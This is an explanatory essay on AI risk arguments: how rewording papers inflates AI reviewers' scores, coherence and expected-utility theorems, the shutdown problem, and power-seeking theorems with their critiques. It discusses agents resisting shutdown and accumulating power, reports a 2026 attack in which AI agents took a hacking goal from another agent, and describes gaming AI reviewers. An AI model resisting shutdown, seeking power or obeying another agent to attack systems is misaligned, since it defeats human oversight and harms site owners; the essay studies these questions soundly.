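Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, studied 99,277 articles that British universities had submitted to a national research assessment. ChatGPT scored each article from its title and abstract. In many fields, long, complex abstracts were more strongly associated with ChatGPT's scores than with the experts' scores. For 500 articles in clinical medicine, the number of words per sentence had a correlation of 0.306 with ChatGPT's scores and 0.150 with scores that Thelwall had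 given the same articles. Kousha and Thelwall also mention earlier work in which AI systems tended to give higher scores to papers with complex statistics, technical terminology or algorithms. These are correlations, and papers with complex statistics may deserve higher scores.

Experiments that change only the wording give better evidence about cause. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) describes a test in which AI systems rewrote 60 papers from the machine-learning conference ICLR. AI reviewers scored the rewritten versions an average of 0.45 points higher on a scale from 1 to 10. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues rephrased only the abstracts and left the scientific content unchanged. Their most effective method raised ratings by about one point on a ten-point scale. It also raised scores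 for soundness, even though rewording an abstract can't make the research sounder.

AI reviewers may also favour the way AI systems write. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers scored AI-written papers above human-written ones on matched topics. When people compared the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps, they more often preferred the human-written paper. But the papers in each pair differed in content as well as style, and pairs chosen for their large gaps are not a fair sample.

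Some AI systems are harder to sway. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) added filler to students' short answers to questions about workplace dilemmas. Their AI scoring system gave the padded answers nearly the same marks, and it lowered the marks when they pasted in a second copy of the answer. Walsh and Ivan work for the testing company that built the system. It was designed to look for particular skills, such as collaboration, whereas a general request to rate a paper's quality gives an AI reviewer much less guidance about what to ignore.

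AI reviewers vary widely in how often they engage with a paper's mathematics. Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026), in *PRAIB*, compared human and AI reviews of 1,000 machine-learning papers and measured how many reviews engaged with the mathematics, for example by discussing a specific equation or theorem. About 43 percent of human reviews did, compared with 76 percent of reviews by GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in 2025, and 29 percent of reviews by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. GPT-5 also engaged with the mathematics in about two thirds of cases where the human reviewer hadn't. The study did not assess whether the comments were correct, and a reviewer can discuss an equation without checking it.

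An AI reviewer that spots a problem may not change its score much. *PaperAnchor* (2026) planted five wrong numbers in each of a set of papers. The AI reviewers often pointed out the errors in their comments but took off less than 3.5 points out of 100. Removing the experiments and all the tables lowered one model's score by about 6 points and did not lower another's. An AI reviewer might therefore remark that an equation is irrelevant and still give the paper the same score, or a higher one.

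One search found no experiment that adds irrelevant equations to papers and measures the change in AI reviewers' scores. Such an experiment would be easier to run than Eriksson's, because researchers can show the same AI system any number of versions in separate sessions, whereas a human who has read an abstract can't read it again as if for the first time. Researchers could therefore test separately the influences that Eriksson's single sentence combined.

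## What do coherence theorems and expected-utility formulas show about AI risk?

Whether readers overrate coherence theorems depends partly on how much the theorems support claims about AI risk. Unlike Eriksson's equation, the theorems are relevant to their subject, since they concern agents that make choices, and nobody in the dispute over them thinks the proofs are wrong. People disagree about whether the theorems' assumptions hold for advanced AI, and about what the conclusion would imply if they did.

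### Expected utility

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, introduces the idea with a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Weighting each result by its probability gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3, so the bet is worth £3 on average. Expected utility works in the same way, but replaces sums of money with how much each outcome matters to the agent:

EU(a) = Σ p(s) × U(a, s)

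Here *a* is an action, *s* is one way the world might be, p(s) is how likely the agent thinks *s* is, and U(a, s) is how much the agent values the outcome of doing *a* if *s* is the case. The sum covers every possible *s*. Suppose losing £4 would leave someone without the bus fare home, so the loss has a utility of −12 and the £10 prize has a utility of 10. The expected utility of the bet is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−12) = −1, so this person should decline it.

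### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known theorem about expected utility in the 1940s. It concerns an agent's preferences between lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The agent acts as if it were maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

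- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B for the agent, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up a certain B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when the chance of C is high enough.
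- **Independence.** If the agent prefers tea to coffee, it also prefers a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.

The utilities come from the agent's preferences. Suppose an agent prefers a beach holiday to a city break, and a city break to staying at home. We can give the beach a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between a guaranteed city break and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of the beach and a 30 percent chance of home, the city break has a utility of 0.7. The agent will therefore prefer a gamble with an 80 percent chance of the beach and a 20 percent chance of home to the city break. These numbers summarize what the agent would choose, not why it has those preferences, and the theorem puts no limit on what the preferences can be about.

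The theorem also doesn't involve trades or losses. People usually add a money-pump argument to support the claim that an agent *should* satisfy the axioms, or that a capable one will.

### A money pump with three fruits

An example in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) has an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. It will pay a little to swap any fruit for one it prefers. If it starts with an apple and a dollar, and each swap costs one cent, a trader can do the following:

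| Trade | Fruit held afterwards | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Apple | $1.00 |
| Apple for quince | Quince | $0.99 |
| Quince for pear | Pear | $0.98 |
| Pear for apple | Apple | $0.97 |

The agent liked every trade but has the same fruit as before and three cents less. After 33 rounds it has one cent left.

This argument against circular preferences is sound provided the agent values money, someone offers the trades, and the agent keeps accepting them without looking ahead. But it covers only part of one axiom. Bales reports that philosophers have constructed money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but none for continuity.

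The nearest thing to a money pump for continuity involves an agent that won't accept even the smallest risk of an outcome it dreads. It would pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent risk of that outcome, and also to avoid a 0.01 percent risk. The agent gets a real reduction in risk each time, so it hasn't suffered a guaranteed loss, though its choices may seem foolish. Bales suggests that an AI built to promote wellbeing might behave like this if it treated the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. Someone could still assume continuity for simplicity, but they would then no longer be deriving all four axioms from the avoidance of sure losses.

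### From money pumps to dangerous AI

Bales traces the argument about AI to the researchers Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, while noting that Yudkowsky's own views are more nuanced. With the steps needed to reach a conclusion about danger, it runs as follows:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| An agent that satisfies the four axioms acts as if it maximizes expected utility | Theorem |
| Someone could lead an agent that violates any of the axioms into a sure loss | Bridging premise, partly supported by money pumps |
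| Advanced AI will not be open to such losses | Bridging premise |
| Advanced AI will act as if it maximizes expected utility | Follows if the steps above are true |
| Such an AI will consistently pursue goals in the world | Bridging premise, because it assumes that the AI's utilities concern outcomes in the world |
| Its goals will conflict with human interests, and it will be capable enough to do great harm | Separate claim about AI |

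Only the first step of the argument is a theorem. The claim that "coherence theorems show that advanced AI will maximize expected utility" also depends on two bridging premises, but a reader cannot tell this from the wording.

### Can an agent with incomplete preferences avoid sure losses?

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no theorem cited in these discussions establishes the claim the argument depends on, that an agent is liable to make dominated choices unless it acts as if it maximizes expected utility. A dominated choice is worse than some available alternative in at least one way the agent cares about and better in none. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is not about dominated choices. Dutch book theorems are about sure losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest because it links undominated strategies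 to expected utility, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

Completeness was controversial long before anyone applied it to AI. The economist Robert Aumann called it "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes his remark in explaining why it drops the axiom.

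An agent violates completeness if it has a preference gap, which is different from indifference. Suppose Ana has job offers in Lisbon and Oslo and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, cutting the Lisbon salary by €100 a year would make her prefer Oslo. But the jobs may be so different that she still prefers neither after the cut. She then has a preference gap between Oslo and the Lisbon job at either salary, even though she prefers the higher Lisbon salary to the lower one.

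No utility function fits these preferences. Ana has no preference between Lisbon and Oslo, so they must have equal utility. The same is true of Oslo and the reduced Lisbon offer. The two Lisbon offers would then have equal utility as well, but Ana prefers one of them.

This seems to leave Ana open to a money pump. Ana holds the Lisbon offer and might swap it for Oslo, having no preference against doing so. For the same reason, Ana might then swap Oslo for the reduced Lisbon offer, and would end up €100 a year worse off than by keeping the original offer.

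Thornley's solution is a rule against choosing any option that is worse than one already turned down. Once Ana has given up Lisbon at full salary, she will refuse Lisbon at the reduced salary and keep Oslo. She can now end up only with Lisbon at full salary or Oslo, and neither is dominated. The rule never requires her to choose against a preference, because she doesn't prefer the reduced Lisbon offer to Oslo. She therefore avoids the sure loss without maximizing expected utility.

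The rule works only if Ana remembers past offers, knows which offers are coming, reasons ahead, and has no circular preferences. If Ana swaps Lisbon for Oslo and the Oslo firm unexpectedly withdraws, Ana may be left with only the reduced Lisbon offer. But that loss comes from not knowing the future, and an agent that maximizes expected utility can be unlucky in the same way.

#### Are there really no coherence theorems?

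Some of Thornley's critics replied that every theorem has assumptions, and that a plain-English summary can't list them all. They considered the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem plainly a coherence theorem, and thought it unfair to say that no coherence theorems exist just because the summaries leave out the completeness assumption. One of these critics also proved a small theorem showing that an agent has no circular preferences if it puts a price on every swap and can't be money-pumped. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that the argument depends on a different theorem, since having no circular preferences is a much weaker property than maximizing expected utility.

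Both sides therefore agree about what has been proved, and part of their disagreement is over a name. But whether a summary mentions the completeness assumption matters a great deal to readers who can't look up the theorem, because not everyone grants that assumption.

A more substantial reply is that the rule makes an agent look much like one with complete preferences. After swapping Lisbon for Oslo, Ana acts as if Oslo were better than the reduced Lisbon offer. An agent with only one gap in its preferences may behave almost the same as an expected-utility maximizer. Thornley answered that agents can have any number of gaps, and those with many might behave quite differently.

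Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is only to model how an AI behaves, not how it makes decisions. Bales mentions this in a footnote without arguing for it in detail, so the point remains open.

#### What would replace expected utility?

Mathematicians can prove similar theorems without completeness, but the conclusions are different. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* represents an agent's preferences with a family of utility functions instead of a single one. In Ana's case, one function might give more weight to sunshine and another to career prospects. Both rank a higher salary in Lisbon above a lower one, but they rank Lisbon and Oslo differently. Ana prefers one option to another only when all the functions rank it higher.

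This approach has odd consequences, which *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) explores with a consumer who has preference gaps between some bundles of apples and oranges. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coin toss will give the consumer either three apples in exchange for one orange or three oranges in exchange for one apple. The average result is a gain of one apple and one orange, which the consumer would certainly like. Each utility function may therefore favour the gamble, even though the consumer doesn't prefer either possible result to not gambling. There is no agreed replacement for expected utility for such agents, so giving up completeness also makes predictions about them less certain.

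#### Why completeness matters for safety

Thornley's 2024 theorem concerns an agent that can press a shutdown button, leave it alone, or prevent anyone from pressing it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists six assumptions behind the theorem, including that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available. Under these assumptions, the agent will reliably prevent anyone from pressing the button if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects after a press.

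An agent with a preference gap between the two fits neither case. Assuming completeness therefore excludes a kind of agent that might allow people to switch it off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), as its title indicates, treats incomplete preferences as a requirement for safety. Someone who believes a theorem has ruled out such agents might not try to build one.

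Thornley's shutdown theorem also needs bridging premises to support a conclusion about AI risk. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* grants that many agents would plausibly expect to do more good by staying on, but asks whether this is enough to show that shutting AI down will be catastrophically difficult. An agent might be willing to block the shutdown button but never be able to.

### Does every agent maximize something?

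*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes and then answers a different objection, raised by AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. A creature that just twitches on the ground, for example, perfectly maximizes the expected value of a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever it actually does in each situation and 0 to everything else. But it isn't pursuing a goal in any sense that should worry us.

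The same trick works on the money pump. The agent that paid three cents to get its apple back might have wanted a quince at noon, a pear at one o'clock and an apple at two. If so, it got what it wanted at a fair price. Grace compares the agent to a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline has not money-pumped this traveller.

The argument about AI therefore has a problem however it describes outcomes. If an outcome can include the whole history of what happened, no behaviour violates the axioms, and we learn nothing about what an AI will do from knowing that it satisfies them. If outcomes are things like fruit and money, the axioms do rule out some behaviour, but the theorem applies whatever the outcomes are, so someone has to show separately that the AI cares about those things and not about the order in which it gets them.

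Bales accepts the objection and concludes that predictions require some knowledge of what an AI's utility function is like. That knowledge might come from studying current systems or from an argument that capable agents tend to have simple utility functions. If an AI gained one unit of utility for every chess game it won, anywhere and at any time, staying switched on and acquiring computers would plausibly help it win more. But this argument for danger depends on the assumption about the AI's goal. The next section covers attempts to use theorems about optimal policies to reach a similar conclusion for most goals at once.

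Shah claimed only that coherence theorems aren't the reason to expect advanced AI to have goals, not that it will have none. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* grants that his argument is technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between the axioms and goal-directed behaviour. Other defenders argue that training provides the connection. Developers usually reward AI systems for results, and an agent that wastes resources cycling through the same options gets worse results. This is a good reason to expect goal-directed AI, and readers can assess it without knowing decision theory.

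### Is there pressure toward coherence?

Grace objects that Shah's argument is about logical possibility, when what matters is how likely each kind of behaviour is. An outside observer can always invent a utility function that fits what an agent does, but the agent may have real internal preferences that conflict with each other. Grace imagines two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy sitting there, and the other is arguing about whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The second car will probably drive off once the couple has settled the argument.

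In another of Grace's examples, an AI assistant agrees to buy its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner ends up paying $6 a week for what looks like less than the original $5 membership offered. If the assistant cares about the owner's money, it has a reason to change how it makes such decisions, and so do its developers. Customers may also prefer a rival product that doesn't make this mistake.

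Grace expects such changes to make an agent more consistent without giving it bizarre new goals. An agent that sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen will probably settle on giving around twelve, and is unlikely to start valuing one exact sequence of trades. The more consistent agent will also pursue its goals more effectively, because it wastes less.

This supports a claim about tendencies, which Grace is careful not to overstate. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still make inconsistent choices between simple gambles. According to AI Impacts, an agent will reform itself only if it can detect the inconsistency, stands to lose enough to care, takes the loss as a reason to become coherent, and can change its own preferences. The pressure to become coherent might be too weak to matter, and it doesn't apply to a system that has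 nothing like preferences.

Bales weighs the pros and cons and doubts that AI will avoid all exploitation. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when no member has them. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Boards still vote, presumably because rivals rarely exploit this or because voting has other advantages.

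Perfect coherence would also give an AI only limited protection from exploitation. Fraudsters usually succeed by giving people false information, and employers and armies by having more power. These methods work even when the victim's preferences are coherent. Checking an enormous set of preferences for consistency also takes computation that could go into something more useful, such as understanding finance better. Bales concludes that developers and competition will push AI toward approximating an expected-utility maximizer, mostly in situations that it often encounters or that carry a serious risk of exploitation. That forecast is plausible, but it is weaker than a reader might expect from an argument that starts with a theorem.

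### Do current AI systems have coherent preferences?

Researchers have begun to test part of the bridging premise empirically by checking whether large language models satisfy the axioms. *Utility Engineering* (2025) applied the definitions of completeness, transitivity and expected utility to the models' choices. Later studies got different results depending on what they measured.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), seven models chose between pairs of outcomes concerning religion, animals, countries or policy. The researchers fitted a utility to each outcome and used the utilities to predict choices they had held back. The predictions were right 94 percent of the time on average, and at least 89 percent for every model and topic. But the paper's subtitle reports a "utility-behavior gap", so this accuracy is weaker evidence of coherence than it looks. A model can express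 consistent preferences when asked without acting on them elsewhere, and the argument about AI risk is about how AI acts.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports nearly perfect completeness for most models and transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1.000, so circular preferences were rare. But when two options were almost identical, some models chose based on where each option appeared. The models also violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding a third option not change how someone compares the first two. This condition is different from the independence axiom.

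*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) used a stricter test. Suppose a model picks A over B 80 percent of the time and B over C 70 percent of the time. If its choices come from a single ranking plus random noise, it should pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time. Every model violated this pattern significantly on every dataset, and no single ranking with noise could explain the violations. A model can violate the pattern and still have few circular preferences, so the result is compatible with the high transitivity scores.

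None of these results refutes Thornley's point about completeness. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* criticizes the usual way of collecting human preference data, which makes people choose between two options and doesn't let them say that the options are incomparable. Forcing a language model to choose has the same drawback. Ana would name a city if someone insisted on an answer, and the gap in her preferences would show up only when a small change in salary didn't change her choice.

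There is also direct evidence that AI systems pursue goals. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) cites the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the site after another AI agent, not a human, gave them that goal. The attack makes it hard to argue that AI systems can't be goal-directed. It supports the conclusion of coherence arguments but doesn't fix the flaw in them, since an agent can pursue a goal effectively without satisfying all four axioms. Levine thinks mathematicians should now look for definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to make both measurable in a real system.

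### One percent of eight billion

A different appeal to expected value needs no theorem. If there is a 1 percent chance that AI will kill everyone, and 8 billion people are alive, the expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80 million. The multiplication is valid, but it adds no support to the 1 percent, as other inputs make clear:

| Assumed probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 800 million |
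| 1 percent | 80 million |
| 0.01 percent | 800,000 |
| 0.0001 percent | 8,000 |

The arithmetic in each line is correct. But a person who thinks the probability is 0.01 percent has no reason to raise it after seeing that 1 percent would give 80 million expected deaths. By the deletion test, the multiplication is relevant to the claim about expected deaths but not to the claim that the risk is 1 percent. That claim needs other evidence, such as the behaviour of AI systems or the quality of their safeguards.

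The figure of 80 million is an average, not a forecast. In this simple example, there is a 99 percent chance that nobody dies and a 1 percent chance that everyone does. The average is useful for comparing policies. A safety measure that cut the risk by a tenth, from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, would save 8 million lives on average, which could justify a very large budget. If the original risk is 0.0001 percent, the same proportional cut would save 800. The decision may therefore depend almost entirely on the probability estimate, which is assumed before the multiplication. But when the stakes are this high, a probability well below 50 percent can still justify expensive precautions, so saying that the disaster probably won't happen does not answer the argument.

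Counting deaths in this way also involves an ethical assumption. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem allows an agent to treat 8 billion deaths as exactly 100 times as bad as 80 million, but doesn't require it. Someone could satisfy the axioms and still consider extinction much worse than that, because it would also prevent all future generations from existing.

Counting future people can make the stakes large enough to outweigh almost any doubt about the probability. With 8 trillion future lives at stake, a one-in-a-million risk gives 8 million expected deaths. In the extreme case, a stranger promises infinite value in return for £100. Bales replies that even an agent that wants infinite value should ask whether paying is the best way to get it, especially as the stranger may be lying. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't support the stranger's argument, because its continuity axiom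 rules out infinite utilities.

### Which steps can a lay reader check?

Lay readers can check more of these arguments than they might expect from the word "theorem." They can follow the fruit trades, multiply 1 percent by 8 billion, and see that someone can design a utility function that a twitching creature maximizes. They can also judge whether companies function despite making inconsistent decisions, and whether rewarding an AI for results is likely to give it goals.

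Readers can't easily check the proof of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, but they don't need to, since nobody disputes it. It is harder to find out what a cited theorem assumes. Few people would respond to one sentence in an article, such as "theorems show that incoherent agents lose money", by looking up the complete class theorem, working through its notation, and noticing that it assumes the agent's preferences are complete.

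Three claims are therefore most likely to seem settled when they aren't: that a capable agent must have complete preferences, that advanced AI will be impossible to exploit, and that maximizing expected utility means pursuing goals in the world. A reader could test a writer's use of the theorem by asking for the evidence for each claim in words, since citing the theorem again would not support any of them.

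## What do power-seeking theorems show about AI risk?

Power-seeking theorems are meant to show that most goals give an agent a reason to stay switched on. They grew out of a debate about instrumental convergence, the idea that some things, such as money or survival, are useful for so many goals that almost any capable agent will pursue them. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that this idea needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. The theorems supply one by representing each goal as a set of numbers. An action promotes a goal if it leads to a higher total.

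The best-known theorems come from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each other state. What happens next depends only on the current state and action. A reward function gives every state a number, and a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. If a policy takes the agent from state *s* to *s₁*, then *s₂* and so on, its total reward is:

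R(s) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and the closer it is to 1, the more later rewards count. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total reward.

### A hub and an off switch

Suppose an agent has two actions. One shuts it down for good. The other takes it to a hub, from which it can move to state A, B or C and stay there forever. Each state's reward is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution, so ties don't happen.

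If γ is very close to 1, rewards collected on the way hardly matter, and the agent should head for the end state with the highest reward. The four end states (shutdown, A, B and C) are equally likely to be the best, and three of them lie beyond the hub. Avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal for three quarters of reward functions, even though none of them gives any special value to survival. This fraction depends on how patient the agent is. With γ = 0, the agent compares only the hub's reward with the shutdown state's reward, so it avoids shutdown for half of reward functions.

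Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the highest total reward the agent can get from state *s*, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change where it already is, and the factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the hub has a power of 0.75, which is the average value of the best of three draws. The shutdown state has a power of 0.5, because an agent there gets only one draw.

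Seeking power in this sense is not always optimal. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where one route leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the lower-power route is optimal for two thirds of reward functions.

### What does "most reward functions" mean?

The example assumes that rewards are random draws, but the theorems use a more general argument. Take any four different rewards, such as 10, 6, 3 and 1, and give the highest to shutdown. Swapping shutdown's reward with that of any other end state makes it optimal to stay on:

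| Arrangement | Shutdown | A | B | C | Best end state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | Shutdown |
| Swap shutdown and A | 6 | 10 | 3 | 1 | A |
| Swap shutdown and B | 3 | 6 | 10 | 1 | B |
| Swap shutdown and C | 1 | 6 | 3 | 10 | C |

There are 24 ways to assign four numbers to four states. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, and each of those six leads to three different arrangements in which the agent should stay on. These are the other 18, so the fraction is again three quarters, and it would be the same whatever the four numbers were.

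Turner and colleagues call a full set of such rearrangements an orbit. In their definition, one option beats another for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many rearrangements favour the first as favour the second. The definition only counts rearrangements, and they acknowledge in a footnote that some may be more likely to occur in practice than others.

With this definition, they prove that if one state's options include a copy of another's (the same structure with the states relabelled), the first state has at least as much power as the second for most reward functions. Under further conditions, keeping options open also tends to be optimal. One condition is roughly that the agent must choose between two actions and can reach the states beyond each only by taking that action.

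Their result about shutdown requires less symmetry. It implies that, for most reward functions, agents that maximize average reward over an unlimited future don't end up in any one particular state that they can never leave. In the video game *Pac-Man*, going left into a ghost ends the game, while going right keeps thousands of outcomes available. Going right therefore tends to be optimal even for reward functions that look nothing like the game's score.

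Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. But they warn that their results "do not mathematically prove that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power".

A claim about trained AI systems needs several bridging premises:

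| In the theorems | What a claim about trained AI needs |
|---|---|
| The agent follows an optimal policy and can see the full state of the world | Real systems, which are imperfect and see only part of the world, behave similarly |
| Every rearrangement of rewards counts equally | Training does not strongly favour goals that allow shutdown |
| Shutdown is one state among many | The AI's goals distinguish many outcomes of staying on but few of being off |
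| Keeping options open is usually optimal | The AI keeps its options open in ways that harm people, and is capable of doing so |

Anyone who cites the theorems without supporting these premises is stretching them.

### Does the agent have to be optimal?

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. It considers any decision-making procedure with an adjustable setting, such as a reward function. A procedure is retargetable if, whenever a setting leads to one kind of outcome, rearranging the setting leads to another kind. If there are always *n* such rearrangements, and they never produce the same setting twice, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to the second kind of outcome as to the first. In the hub example, *n* is 3, which again gives three quarters.

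Suppose Pac-Man can die, reach a cherry or reach an apple, and each outcome has a different utility. A player that maximizes utility survives in four of the six ways to assign three utilities to these outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli also count as retargetable a player that picks one of the three outcomes at random and a player that reads a number from 1 to 6 and dies only if it is 1. A player that always dies, whatever its setting, isn't retargetable.

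The result is broad enough to include the random player, so it implies little about motives. That player survives two times in three because two of the three outcomes involve survival, not because survival is useful to it. It is therefore misleading to call such a player "power-seeking".

Turner and Tadepalli's stronger argument is that better training methods will be easier to retarget. Their example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which a player explores a temple and collects items. Suppose the first room contains a key, and a sword lies a few rooms away. A training method that explores well will produce a player that stays for the key or leaves for the sword, depending on which is worth more. An older method, DQN, explored so poorly that its player couldn't get out of the first room, whatever the items were worth.

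Developers want methods they can direct at many tasks, so this part of the argument is plausible. It supports the claim that a capable training method could produce a system that avoids shutdown, but how often that happens depends on which rewards developers choose and what systems learn from them. Turner and Tadepalli list cases where their results are not concerning or don't apply, including an AI that shares human interests and a procedure that isn't retargetable.

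### Is the count a probability?

The number of rearrangements that favour an outcome is a guide to its probability only if the process that produces goals isn't much more likely to produce some goals than others. Turner and colleagues admitted that developers usually try to specify a good reward function, but thought it might still be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

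Turner later rejected this use of the theorems for a deeper reason. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that trained agents do not generally optimize reward. During training, reward strengthens or weakens the tendencies that led to it. A dog given biscuits for fetching sticks may come to like fetching, without making biscuits its overriding goal. If the same is true of AI, proving what is optimal for a reward function doesn't show what a system trained with it will do.

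In May 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post presenting the earlier results, and called the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of making AI systems do what people want. Turner also recommended the work with Tadepalli as more realistic about reward. But in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner regretted having "misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems". A footnote named both papers and described Turner as "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments".

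Turner did not withdraw the proofs, and his change of mind doesn't settle whether the theorems matter. But the 2024 essay gives a reason for distrusting counts, taken from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. Suppose a neural network learns to add pairs of numbers below 10,000 from a limited set of examples. Each new problem has 19,999 possible answers, only one correct. A function chosen at random from all those that fit the examples would get about one new problem in 20,000 right. But real networks do learn to add, because training favours some functions enormously over others.

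The addition example refutes the inference from "most functions do X" to "training will probably produce a system that does X", but it doesn't show that training favours safe goals. Turner was mainly disputing the claim that chatbots trained mostly to predict text would turn out to be secretly plotting against people, which is narrower than AI risk in general. He set aside systems that developers deliberately train to act as agents, and agreed in reply to a comment that very long training of that kind could be a very bad idea. Developers now build AI agents, so the essay is less reassuring about them than its title suggests.

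#### Goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to include the effect of training. They began with the set of goals for which the agent's behavior in training is optimal. In the game *CoinRun*, for example, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" are both in the set. When experimenters moved the coin after training, an agent ignored it and ran to the end.

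Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or continue. Its behaviour in training doesn't constrain the rewards of states it never visited, so swapping those rewards produces another goal that fits the training equally well. If there are *n* suitable states that the agent could keep returning to, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. This minimum is three quarters for three such states and 99 percent for 99.

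The proof assumes that the agent learns a goal, that training picks this goal at random from the compatible set, and that no state from training is reachable from the new situation. It also assumes that there are finitely many states, that the agent cares a great deal about the future, and that no reward is negative. The last assumption matters because the agent collects the shutdown reward once but can collect other rewards repeatedly. If those rewards could be negative, the agent might prefer to shut down to avoid them.

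Random selection is the most doubtful assumption. It implies that the agent's attitude to an unfamiliar off switch is unrelated to anything it has learned. But a network that can add numbers it never saw in training has generalized from its examples. *CoinRun* shows that agents sometimes generalize wrongly, but not that they choose at random. Krakovna and Kramar listed all these simplifications and called for work on how likely they are to hold.

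#### Could the agent easily have had other values?

Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) continues the criticism made in an earlier working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Thorstad objects that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing might value helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Three quarters of the rearrangements of these values give a crime the highest value, just as three quarters in the hub example favour staying on. Adding more crimes to the list would raise the fraction without making the person more likely to commit one.

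The objection works against the count, but Thorstad's argument also depends on training reliably giving AI systems decent values. Thorstad thinks a highly intelligent system would need far less than perfect moral learning to see that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. To show that language models understand such things, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner. The model refused and gave sensible reasons, but its answer, like the stated preferences in the coherence studies, is weak evidence about how an AI agent would act.

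### How many states is being switched off?

The fraction of reward functions that favour staying on also depends on how the model divides the world into states. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In each one it does something harmless, such as counting sheep.

Suppose Dreamland has nine states and the hub still leads to three. With independent rewards and a patient agent, the best end state lies beyond the hub only 3 times in 12. The argument used to predict resistance to shutdown now implies that three quarters of agents will choose Dreamland. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most reward functions favor it too.

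Thorstad says defenders must choose between two replies. If they accept the prediction, developers could easily remove the danger by offering AI systems a Dreamland. If they say that a sensible agent would see little difference among the sheep-counting states, they give up the assumption that made counting states informative.

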